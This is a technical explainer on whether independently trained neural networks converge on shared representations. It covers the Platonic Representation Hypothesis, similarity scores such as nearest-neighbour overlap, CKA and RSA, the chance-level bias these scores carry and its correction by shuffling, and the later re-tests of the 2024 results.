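# Limits of convergence between independently trained neural networks

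## What convergence would mean, and how agreement is scored

A neural network takes in an input as numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or codes for the words in a sentence, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. The list at a given layer is the network's representation, or embedding, of the input at that layer. It often has hundreds or thousands of entries, so it marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, where inputs that the network treats as alike lie close together. A training algorithm shapes this space by starting from random internal weights and adjusting them until the network does well at some task, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text.

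Two independently trained networks need not represent the same input with the same numbers. Even if they share a design and are trained on the same photographs, they usually start from different weights and receive the data in a different order, because these random choices depend on a number called the seed. The 17th number in one network's representation may respond to fur, while the 17th in the other responds to nothing nameable. Researchers therefore compare similarity structure, which describes which inputs from a fixed set each network places close together and which far apart. In this literature, "alignment" means the degree to which two networks share that structure, not the alignment of AI with human values. The comparison also works across modalities (kinds of data such as images, text or audio). For example, researchers can give photographs to an image model and their captions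 to a language model, then check whether the photographs that lie close together have captions that lie close together.

Full convergence would mean that two networks represent the same items with the same similarity structure at every level of detail, from the gap between animals and vehicles down to which of two huskies looks more like a third. Partial convergence is agreement above chance that falls short of this.

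### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks with different designs, training objectives, data and modalities are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall, as networks know it only through data such as photographs and sentences. Under the hypothesis, models should recover more of the reality behind the data as they grow and train on more data and tasks, and so come to resemble one another.

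The convergence hypothesis claims that good models agree with each other and that what they agree on reflects the world. Their agreement could instead reflect, say, the habits of the people who build them, a possibility that Huh and colleagues list among their limitations. Measured agreement supports the first claim directly, but supports the second only with further argument. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, on which models may converge toward a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

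Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on the 19 classification tasks of a standard benchmark. They counted a task as solved if a model reached 80% of the best performance among the 78. They then measured how far the models agreed about the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs of places from a separate dataset. Models that solved many tasks agreed closely with one another, much more than models that solved few did. However, only 17 of the models are vision transformers, a newer design, while 60 are convolutional networks that learned by a contrastive method (explained below) from a wide assortment of real and synthetic image sets. The weak models probably differ in training data as well as competence, and the differences in data may explain some of their disagreement.

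In a more surprising comparison, Huh and colleagues tested whether vision models and language models agree. They took 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions and checked whether an image's neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's neighbours in a language model. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Since nobody knows beforehand which layers should match, they scored every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Agreement with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted text. It was highest for CLIP, a family of image models that learns from captions, and fell after CLIP was trained further on image labels. Language models that agreed more with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

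Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is the multitask scaling hypothesis, that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. Each added task or training example rules out some candidates, so broadly trained models have fewer ways to differ. The second, the capacity hypothesis, assumes that a single best representation exists. Small models cannot express it and reach different approximations, while large models of any design can come close to it. But a large network could also reach the same answers in its own needlessly complicated way. The third, the simplicity bias hypothesis, addresses this possibility. Deep networks tend toward simple solutions even when the training objective doesn't require them, and if this tendency strengthens with size, large models should end up in a smaller set of solutions.

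All of these pressures shrink the set of available representations, but none of them determines how far. The capacity argument also depends on there being a single optimum, which it assumes without showing. Even with a smaller set, models could agree on broad categories and still disagree about the details.

### The idealised argument

Huh and colleagues also derived a possible endpoint mathematically, which they present as one candidate among several. They assume a world made of separate events that occur in sequence with certain probabilities. Each modality records every event by a fixed rule. For example, a camera turns event z into an image x, and a writer turns it into a sentence y. Each rule is one-to-one, meaning that different events always give different records. The event can therefore be recovered from either the image or the sentence, which are just two labels for it.

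Next comes a count of how often events occur near each other in time. Let P(a, b) be the probability of drawing a and b as a pair from within some short window, and P(a) and P(b) their probabilities taken singly. Their pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

PMI is zero when a and b occur together as often as they would if they were independent. If thunder and lightning occur in the same window eight times as often as that, their PMI is log 8.

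A contrastive learner trains on this very distinction. It receives pairs of observations, some from the same window and some thrown together at random, and has to tell the genuine pairs from the random ones. It does so by the dot product of the two representations, f(a) · f(b), a number that grows as the two lists of numbers line up. The best possible classifier would output the log odds that a pair is genuine. If a share p of the training pairs is genuine, these log odds are

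log [ p · P(a, b) / ((1 − p) · P(a) · P(b)) ] = PMI(a, b) + log [ p / (1 − p) ]

The last term is the same for every pair. With enough data and good enough optimisation, then, the similarity of two items in the learner's representation approaches their PMI plus a constant. (It can equal it exactly only if some set of vectors has those dot products. Huh and colleagues prove that this holds when the world is smooth enough, under a condition they call somewhat strict.)

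Under the one-to-one rule, images and sentences are different labels for the same events, and relabelling events does not change how often they occur together. The PMI of two images therefore equals the PMI of the events behind them, which equals the PMI of the two corresponding sentences. A learner with only images and a learner with only sentences arrive at the same table of similarities, up to a constant.

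Something like this happens with real data on colour. Huh and colleagues computed the PMI of pixel colours that lie within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used it to arrange the colours in space. They also took the embeddings of 20 colour words from two text models. Both the photographs and the text models gave roughly the layout of human colour perception. Colour is a favourable case, since the match between basic colours and their names is fairly close to one-to-one.

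The one-to-one assumption usually fails in practice. A photograph of a street has many correct captions, and "a dog on a beach" fits millions of photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly covers only lossless views, and that information missing from one modality may cap the agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' Wikipedia test also assumes one caption per image and one image per caption. The proof describes a learner that sorts genuine pairs from random ones, whereas the language models in the test learn to predict the next word. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive training picks up co-occurrence too, but their derivation does not cover such training.

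### Three ways to score agreement

Both of the 2024 results rest on the mutual nearest-neighbour score. It needs a set of n items, called the gallery, and a number k. For each item i, let A(i) be the k items that network A places closest to it, and B(i) the k items that network B places closest. Then

score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

which is the average share of neighbours in common. A score of 1 means that every item has the same k neighbours in both networks, and 0 means that no item shares any.

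A hypothetical example uses five captioned pictures, showing a wolf, a husky, a poodle, a sheep and a fire engine. To keep the arithmetic easy, each network places them along a line, although real networks use many dimensions and the score compares angles between vectors. The image model arranges them by appearance, with the wolf at 0, the husky at 1, the poodle at 5, the sheep at 6 and the fire engine at 12. The language model places the two dogs close together and moves the wolf toward the sheep, because the two often appear together in fables. Its positions are husky 0, poodle 1, wolf 4, sheep 6 and fire engine 12. With k = 2, the neighbours are as follows.

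| Item | Nearest two, image model | Nearest two, language model | Shared | Share of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | husky, poodle | sheep, poodle | 1 | 0.5 |
| Husky | wolf, poodle | poodle, wolf | 2 | 1.0 |
| Poodle | sheep, husky | husky, wolf | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sheep | poodle, husky | wolf, poodle | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fire engine | sheep, poodle | sheep, wolf | 1 | 0.5 |

The shares add up to 3, and 3 divided by 5 gives a score of 0.6. This is only 0.1 above the average for two unrelated networks in so small a gallery. Huh and colleagues' overview of metrics describes this one as intersection over union, which would give the wolf 1/3, but their formula divides by k and gives it 1/2. The difference matters when recomputing published scores.

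The score does not depend on the order of the k neighbours, on anything beyond the k-th, or on the actual distances. If the fire engine moved from 12 to 1,200 in one network, the score would still be 0.6.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes every pair of items into account. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to compare networks. Write one network's representations as a table X with a row for each item, write the other's as Y, and shift every column so that its mean is zero. In its linear form,

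CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula looks as if it compares features, but the top line equals what one gets by listing the dot products between all pairs of items in each network, multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and adding up. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it, and runs from 0 to 1. In a test with ten networks of one design and different starting weights, it found the matching layer 99.3% of the time, against 45.4% for linear regression and about 15% at best for an older family of correlation methods.

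CKA sensibly ignores rotation and uniform scaling, since neither changes which items are relatively close. It also nearly ignores fine variation. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA weights each direction by how much the items vary along it, so a few broad contrasts can decide the result. The five pictures have a CKA of 0.67, but this drops to 0.11 without the fire engine, because nearly all of the agreement came from the difference between a vehicle and four animals. The same thing happens in trained networks. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks that had learned to sort small photographs into ten classes, the second-to-last layers had 64 units each but shared only about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes.

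Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) sets out the problem it addresses: to test a computer model against brain recordings, one would otherwise need to know which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, explain how to do without that knowledge. One records the response to each item, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of responses within each system, and then correlates the two lists of dissimilarities:

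RSA = correlation of d_A(i, j) with d_B(i, j), over all pairs i < j

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation ignores the overall scale of the distances, and the rank (Spearman) correlation uses only their order. Neither gives special weight to close pairs, which are a small share of the total. Among 1,024 items, at most 10,240 of the 523,776 pairs join an item to one of its ten nearest neighbours. RSA can therefore be high even when two networks disagree about nearly every close comparison. For the five pictures, RSA with the Pearson correlation is 0.63, but it falls to −0.35 without the fire engine. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites a result that linear CKA is equivalent to a version of RSA under certain conditions.

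The evidence for the hypothesis depends on which score is used. Huh and colleagues tried CKA early on and found only a very weak trend towards more agreement among better models, even within the same modality. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours because CKA is sensitive to comparisons that may not matter, such as the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates. They also tried a hybrid of the two scores, and the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. Their reasoning is defensible, but relying on neighbours narrows the finding. In the 2024 data, better models agree more about which items are near each other, but it is much less clear that they agree more about the similarity structure as a whole.

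### The score of 0.16

In the comparison of language models with vision models, the mutual nearest-neighbour score reached 0.16 out of a possible 1. With k = 10, an image and its caption shared, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give a score of about 0.01, so chance does not explain the agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment, with noise making up the rest, or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

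The two readings lead to different predictions. If the shortfall is noise, because many candidates are about equally near and each network picks among them more or less arbitrarily, then two good image models should score about as low against each other on the same photographs. If image and text models really order the items differently, two image models should agree with each other far better than either agrees with a language model, and the gap should persist as the models improve. The 0.16 score alone doesn't show which reading is right. The upward trend doesn't either, since a score may climb steadily toward a limit well below 1.

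### Similarity structure, features and outputs

The hypothesis and all three scores concern similarity structure. But people also use "convergence" to mean that networks contain the same individual features or give the same outputs, and networks can converge in one of these senses without converging in another.

A feature is a unit or direction in a network that responds to something in particular, such as fur or French text. Dot products between items determine a set of vectors only up to rotation, so two networks could have a CKA of exactly 1 while no single unit in one behaves like any single unit in the other. The idealised argument would therefore establish nothing about features even if all its assumptions held. Kornblith and colleagues cite earlier work that looked for groups of neurons in one network that could replace groups in another. In the intermediate layers, the matching groups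 were very small.

A network's outputs are the probabilities it assigns to each label or each possible next word. Kornblith and colleagues show that networks can have identical outputs without having identical similarity structure. Multiplying one layer's representation by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by the inverse, leaves every output unchanged. But it can change the distances between items in the first of those layers, and therefore all three scores. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues in which networks agreed in function although their internal representations did not match.

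Models that represent inputs similarly can also differ in how they compute answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the representations of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters agree mainly in the layers that process the input, before the models reach a decision. That agreement did not extend to the computations that produce an answer, and it was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

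## Checking a similarity score against chance

The chance level for the mutual nearest-neighbour score is close to zero. With CKA, two unrelated networks can score 0.5 or more, and the score rises with their size, so a plot of CKA against model size may slope upward even if the models aren't converging. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) traced this problem to the width of large networks (how many numbers make up a representation) and their depth (how many layers they have), and proposed a correction for both.

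### Width

Suppose two networks have nothing in common, so each represents n items with independent random numbers, d per item, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA compares two tables of dot products between items, one for each network. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an item with itself, which is a sum of d squares and so is about d. The other entries average zero, and their squares average d.

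In the top line of CKA, the products away from the diagonal cancel out, because the networks are unrelated. On the diagonal each of the n products is about d², which makes nd² in all. The bottom line depends on the size of the tables. The squared entries of one table add up to about nd² on the diagonal and n²d elsewhere. This total is the same for both networks, so it is also the bottom line. (Centring the columns changes little when n is large.) The result is

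CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 items, as in Huh and colleagues' test, two unrelated networks would score 0.2 at width 256, 0.5 at width 1,024 and 0.8 at width 4,096. These scores are high only because each item's similarity to itself is high in both networks. In real networks a few directions carry most of the variation, so the chance score depends on a smaller effective width (the square of the sum of the variances along the main directions, divided by the sum of their squares). A score of 0.8 is therefore the worst case for a network 4,096 wide.

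Width also inflates the score of networks that do have something in common. If two networks would have a CKA of 0.25 on unlimited items, the same arithmetic gives an expected score of 0.85 with 1,024 items and a width of 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA approaches 1 as width grows with the number of items fixed, whatever the true value. CKA also rose with width when they fed the same inputs to unrelated random networks. Among real vision models of the same family that differ only in width, pairs with greater total width needed a larger correction (correlation 0.88).

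RSA largely avoids the problem. It leaves out the comparison of each item with itself and subtracts the average distance. On random data, its chance level stayed near zero at every width tested.

The neighbour score has a small chance level that does not depend on width. If networks A and B are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbours in A has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k neighbours in B. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), or 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. Because this chance level depends on the gallery size n, raw neighbour scores from galleries of different sizes are not comparable.

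### Depth

Huh and colleagues report the score of the best-matching pair of layers, which also raises the chance level. The highest of many chance scores is above the average chance score, and deeper networks have more scores to choose from. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 have 768 pairs of layers. If the 768 scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average, compared with about one for two models with two layers each. Neighbouring layers have similar representations, so the real effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

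Gröger and colleagues demonstrated the effect with synthetic models of 2 to 128 layers. They filled each layer with independent random numbers, so no layer in one model was related to any layer in the other. The highest CKA across layer pairs still rose with the number of layers. In practice the two problems compound, because deep networks also tend to be wide, which raises the chance level for each of their many layer pairs.

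### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues measure the chance level by breaking the pairing between the two networks' items, instead of trying to derive it for every score and every kind of data. The procedure for a single pair of layers is as follows.

1. Compute the score s with the true pairing, in which each image goes with its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image goes with a random one, and compute the score again. Each network keeps its width and its own similarity structure, and only the correspondence between the items is lost.
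3. Repeat the shuffle K times, with K at least 200.
4. Sort the K shuffled scores together with the true one. The threshold t is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms, usually 0.05.
5. Rescale the true score so that the threshold becomes zero:

calibrated score = max( (s − t) / (1 − t), 0 )

A perfect score of 1 stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. If a score has a different maximum, that maximum replaces the 1s in the fraction. The same shuffles also give a p-value, the share of the K + 1 values that are at least as high as the true score.

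When the reported score is the highest across many layer pairs, each shuffled score must also be the highest across those pairs. The procedure applies each shuffle to all layers of one model at once, recomputes the score for every layer pair, and keeps the highest. After K shuffles, it sets the threshold from the K scores it kept. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the best isn't enough. When Gröger and colleagues tried this on their synthetic models, the result still rose with depth.

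Calibration can reverse a trend, as a hypothetical example shows. A small and a large language model are each compared with the same vision model, using 200 shuffles. The threshold is the 191st of the 201 scores (200 shuffled and one true), sorted from lowest to highest. If the true score is higher than all the shuffled ones, this is the tenth-highest shuffled score. Suppose the small model's best CKA is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.30, so its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.14. The large model's best CKA is 0.62, but its threshold is 0.57 because it is wider and deeper, so its calibrated score is (0.62 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.12. CKA is 0.22 higher for the large model than for the small one, but agreement beyond chance is slightly lower.

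Calibration changes the neighbour score much less. With 1,024 items and k = 10, chance scores vary by only about 0.001 around their average of 0.0098 if the items behave independently. Even the best of 768 layer pairs would rarely pass 0.014 by chance, so calibration lowers the raw score of 0.16 from the 2024 test to roughly 0.15.

On random data, the procedure found agreement in at most 5% of cases, as it should with α = 0.05. Calibrated CKA also gave scores close to those from an existing formula that corrects CKA's width bias. Unlike the formula, shuffling also works for scores that have no such correction, and it accounts for the choice of the best layer.

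### The re-test of the 2024 result

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of images to eight times that number. They computed how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

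| Similarity score | Model pairs | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKA–neighbour hybrid, k = 10 | 204 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Procrustes rotates one network's points to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. It is slow to calibrate, so its figures come only from pairs that include a DINOv2 vision model. Unbiased CKA leaves out each item's similarity to itself, which removes most of the width effect before calibration. Its uncalibrated scores still had a correlation of 0.65 with capability, and choosing the best layer may account for much of that.

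The trend remained in the neighbour scores, which Huh and colleagues had relied on, so their main evidence holds after the correction. The trend in the global scores mostly disappeared. Gröger and colleagues say that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size, which is a little strong given a correlation of 0.45. But that correlation is hard to interpret because the 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models and are far from independent. For unbiased CKA, no correlation remains. The comparison does not include RSA, the global score that width affects least.

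All 204 pairs still agreed more than expected by chance (p below 0.05), by both CKA and the neighbour score. So vision and language models do share some global similarity structure, but the re-test gives little reason to think that they share more of it as they improve. The correlations in the table describe how regularly a score rises, not how high it gets, and the neighbour score is still low even though it rises very regularly.

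The same pattern appeared in video. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a family of video models, on 1,024 videos. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with model size. The neighbour score rose with the size of the language model, but only for the two larger video models. With the smaller ones, it stayed low however large the language model was, so the weaker model seems to limit agreement.

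Gröger and colleagues tested whether models agree on distances within neighbourhoods, using a version of CKA that counts only very close items. Raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores fell to about zero, and most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance. They concluded that models come to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The test is weak support for the claim about distances, though, because counting only very close items leaves almost every entry in the tables near zero except each item's similarity to itself. There may be little left for two networks to agree on. With wider settings, agreement was significant again, although its trend with model size flattened out.

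Gröger and colleagues note that there is no natural scale for deciding how much similarity amounts to convergence, so they report whether there is evidence of similarity above chance and do not claim proof. They also note that shuffling assumes the items are interchangeable. If a gallery held ten photographs of each of a hundred birds, free shuffling would break up these groups as well as the pairing, and the threshold could come out too low. To avoid this, the shuffles would have to keep the groups together. The paper leaves open why neighbourhoods should converge when the global structure doesn't.

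### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the re-test changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and depends only on which items are neighbours. CKA and Procrustes are global and also depend on numerical similarities or distances. When CKA loses its trend and the neighbour score keeps it, the reason could equally be the change from local to global or the change from relational structure (which items are related) to metric geometry (how far apart they are).

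Separating the two requires a local and a global score for relations, and a local and a global score for distances. The neighbour score measures local relations. For global relations, You et al. use a minimum spanning tree, which joins all n items with n − 1 links. To build it, one sorts all pairs of items from closest to farthest and goes down the list, linking each pair unless earlier links already connect the two items. The score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common, regardless of the links' lengths.

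In the earlier example of five pictures, the image model's tree links wolf to husky, husky to poodle, poodle to sheep, and sheep to fire engine. The language model's tree links husky to poodle, poodle to wolf, wolf to sheep, and sheep to fire engine. Two of the four links appear in both trees, so the overlap is 0.5. The chance level is 2/n, which is 0.4 for five items but only 0.002 for 1,024. Neither this chance level nor that of the neighbour score depends on width.

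Distances come in through a weight. Each neighbour or link that the two networks share now counts for

w = exp( −|log D_A − log D_B| / τ )

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two networks, each divided by that network's 90th-percentile distance, and τ is the tolerance. If the lengths match, w is 1. The smaller the tolerance, the more a mismatch costs. In the example, sheep and fire engine are 6 apart in both networks, so their link keeps its full weight. Husky and poodle are 4 apart in one and 1 apart in the other, so at τ = 1 their link counts for a quarter, and the tree overlap drops from 0.5 to 0.31. At τ = 0.1 the link counts for practically nothing and the overlap is 0.25.

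You et al. applied all of this to the same kind of test, using 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images, and calibrated the scores by shuffling. When only relations counted, every pair agreed above chance, both in neighbours and in trees. Both kinds of agreement grew with model size. The average rank correlation between size and agreement was 0.91 for neighbours and 0.77 for trees within families of language models, and 0.76 and 0.89 within families of vision models. They conclude that relational structure converges globally as well as locally.

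The tree is global only in that it connects every item, and You and colleagues acknowledge that its links need not be long. At least half of the links join an item to its nearest neighbour, because the tree always includes a link that does this for each item, and one link can do it for at most two items. Neighbour scores and tree overlaps had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs, but this may be partly because they count many of the same links. An overlap computed only on the links that bridge separate clusters would be better evidence of global agreement.

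The next table shows how much calibrated agreement remained as You et al. required distances to match more closely. The percentages are relative to the calibrated agreement when distances are ignored.

| Tolerance τ | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left | Pairs above chance, neighbours | Pairs above chance, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 204 | 204 |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 204 | 204 |
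| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 183 | 82 |

The local and global scores fall at nearly the same rate until the tolerance τ becomes very small, which supports the claim that distances matter more than scale. The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because any mismatch lowers the scores more as the tolerance shrinks. At τ = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps a weight of 0.39, about what the neighbour score keeps on average. This suggests that the networks' distances for shared neighbours differ by roughly 10% after rescaling. That difference isn't large, but it isn't strong evidence of agreement either, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway. At τ = 0.01, the same 10% mismatch reduces the link's weight to almost zero, and it would be surprising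 if separately trained networks matched closely enough to avoid this.

The trend with model size is more informative, because a rank correlation would not change if stricter settings shrank all the scores in proportion. For language models, the correlation between size and neighbour agreement fell from 0.91 to 0.74 at τ = 1 and to 0.38 at τ = 0.1. For trees it fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and then 0.39. At the strictest settings, so little agreement remains that noise could change the order of the models. Noise is a less likely explanation for the fall to 0.38, because more than a third of the agreement remains at that point and all 204 pairs are above chance. The trend with vision model size held up better, staying at about 0.7 for both scores at τ = 0.1 and disappearing only at stricter settings. Larger vision models do seem to agree more with language models on distances, as long as the match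 need not be very exact.

The overall pattern held when You et al. rescaled the distances differently, and when they replaced them with cosine similarities or with distances that adapt to the local shape of the data. They also found it in 143 pairs of a video or image model with a language model. They note that the tree captures only one form of global structure and that others may behave differently.

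The trend in CKA may have disappeared in the re-test because CKA depends on numerical similarities, and agreement on those grows less reliably with model size than agreement on which items belong together. Its disappearance therefore does not establish that convergence is limited to local neighbourhoods.

### Agreement among language models

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared language models with one another and found strong global agreement but weak agreement in local neighbourhoods, which looks like the opposite of Gröger and colleagues' result. "Scale" in the title refers to the scale of the comparison, from close sentences to all sentences. The study does not examine whether larger models agree more.

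Wu and Khosla used RSA to compare 16 open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Half are encoders such as BERT, which read a whole sentence at once, and the rest are models from the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, which predict the next word. Each sentence's representation came from the second-to-last layer. This layer was fixed in advance and RSA is barely sensitive to width, so the two problems that Gröger and colleagues identified probably did not inflate Wu and Khosla's figures.

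Neighbourhood-weighted RSA compares two models at different scales. It keeps the distance ranks of ordinary rank-based RSA but counts only pairs in which one sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models. As k grows, it becomes ordinary RSA. On 10,000 sentences from the web, the correlation was about 0.10 with k = 50, about 0.31 with k = 2,000, and about 0.53 over all pairs.

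Part of this rise comes from the way the method selects pairs. If two models are unrelated, a pair selected because it is close in one model will usually not be close in the other. Small distances in one model then go with larger distances in the other, which makes the correlation negative, about −0.6 in an idealised case. A local score of 0.10 is therefore much further above chance than it looks, and it can't be compared directly with the global 0.53. Wu and Khosla tried a version without this flaw, which weights every pair by its closeness in both models combined. The pattern was the same, so selection does not explain the whole rise. Correlations also tend to shrink when distances cover a narrow range, as they do among neighbours, and this affects both versions. A shuffled baseline for each neighbourhood size would show how much of the gap is real.

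Even taken at face value, Wu and Khosla's result is compatible with that of Gröger and colleagues. Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement rises with capability, while Wu and Khosla asked how high it is for a given pair of models. As Wu and Khosla note, a low score can rise steadily while a higher one stays flat. The neighbour score in the vision–language test is low, at 0.16 or less. The two studies also measure different things within a neighbourhood. If two models choose the same ten neighbours for a sentence but rank them differently, the neighbour score is perfect but the correlation of distances is poor. The finding by You and colleagues that relations agree better than distances is consistent with this, although it comes from comparisons of images or video with text.

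Wu and Khosla also grouped sentences by their linguistic properties instead of by distance. For each of five kinds of group, a language model wrote 50 variants of each of 150 sentences. The average RSA was 0.48 among the 150 original sentences, 0.50 among variants with the same meaning, and 0.52 among variants that posed the same task. It was lower among variants from the same context (0.46), those that differed only in the people or things they mentioned (0.44), and especially those that shared only their grammatical form (0.33). Models can therefore have low agreement on nearest neighbours but fairly high agreement on 50 paraphrases of one sentence. These findings are compatible because paraphrases need not be nearest neighbours, but they show that "local" agreement depends on how the neighbourhood is defined.

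Another experiment tested which properties of a sentence the agreement depends on. One model received the original sentences, and the other received altered versions. Swapping the roles in "The president advised the doctor" hardly affected the agreement, nor did changing the order of events or the clause structure. For these sentences, the models seem to agree mostly because they receive the same words. But adding or removing a negation cut RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. In a separate set of sentences, paraphrasing lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22, so shared words do not fully explain the agreement. All the sentences were in English. An alteration can also change several properties at once, so the exact cause of a drop is uncertain.

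Finally, Wu and Khosla gave both models the same nonsense texts. RSA was 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words, 0.34 for sentences with invented content words, and 0.31 for lists of invented words alone. Lists of invented words describe no events, so agreement on them can't come from a shared model of the events behind the text. It probably reflects form, such as spelling or length. Calibrating against shuffled pairings of the texts would not remove this agreement, because two models that respond to text length agree only when they receive the same texts. A calibrated score above zero shows that two networks have something in common, but it may be as superficial as a shared response to text length.

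## Estimating what one modality can tell about another

Images and captions differ in what they contain, and a model can't represent something its input gives no evidence of. Huh and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own hypothesis, and concede that two models with access to fundamentally different information cannot converge to the same representation. They ask whether language can convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Touch has a similar limit, since it reveals an object's shape but not its colour.

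Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis as a starting point for repairing it. In this version, models converge to the same representation if the inputs carry enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise their alignment rises only to a cap, which depends on each model's capacity and the mutual information between the inputs. They leave open whether this cap matters in practice.

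Mutual information measures how much one learns about one thing by observing another. It builds on entropy, the uncertainty about something before observing it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If H(X, Y) is the entropy of an image and its caption taken together, their mutual information is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

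The mutual information between images and captions equals the average pointwise mutual information (PMI) of an image and its own caption. It includes anything about the image that can be inferred from the caption, even if the caption doesn't state it. For example, a caption that mentions a ripe banana indicates that the image probably contains yellow, without naming the colour.

Two networks' representations never have more mutual information than their inputs do. This follows from the data processing inequality. Each network computes its representation from its own input, and this computation can lose information about the other modality but cannot add any.

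### Four shapes and four colours

A toy world of 16 objects shows what the cap does and doesn't restrict. There is one object for each combination of four shapes (cube, sphere, cone, cylinder) and four colours, and all are equally likely. Images show both properties, so an image carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Captions name only the shape, so a caption carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The image determines the caption, so the two together carry 4 bits, and their mutual information is 4 + 2 − 4 = 2 bits. The image's other 2 bits are about colour, which the caption omits.

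Suppose differences in shape dominate the image model's space, so the red cube's three nearest neighbours are the other three cubes. The language model receives the same caption for every cube and gives all four the same representation, so the red cube has the same three nearest neighbours in its space. At k = 3 the neighbour score is 1, even though the captions lack half the information in the images.

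At k = 1, the image model has a single nearest neighbour for the red cube, perhaps the orange one. The language model has three cubes tied at distance zero. Breaking the tie at random would select the orange cube a third of the time, giving an expected score of 1/3. A coarse score can therefore miss lost information that a finer one detects.

The cap in bits is also not a cap on any particular score. If colour dominates the image space instead, the red cube's three nearest neighbours are the red sphere, cone and cylinder. None of them is a cube, so the score at k = 3 drops from 1 to 0, although the inputs still share 2 bits. CKA varies in the same way. Let the image model encode shape and colour in separate blocks of numbers, with differences of size a between shapes and b between colours, and let the language model encode shape alone. Then

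CKA = a² / √(a⁴ + b⁴)

This is 0.97 if shape differences are twice as large as colour differences, 0.71 if they are equally large, and 0.24 if they are half as large.

Sharing plenty of information doesn't guarantee agreement either. Two image models could both keep all 4 bits and still score 0 at k = 3 if one arranged the objects by shape and the other by colour. Turning a cap in bits into a cap on a score would require knowing how the models arrange the information they keep.

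### Captions with more and less detail

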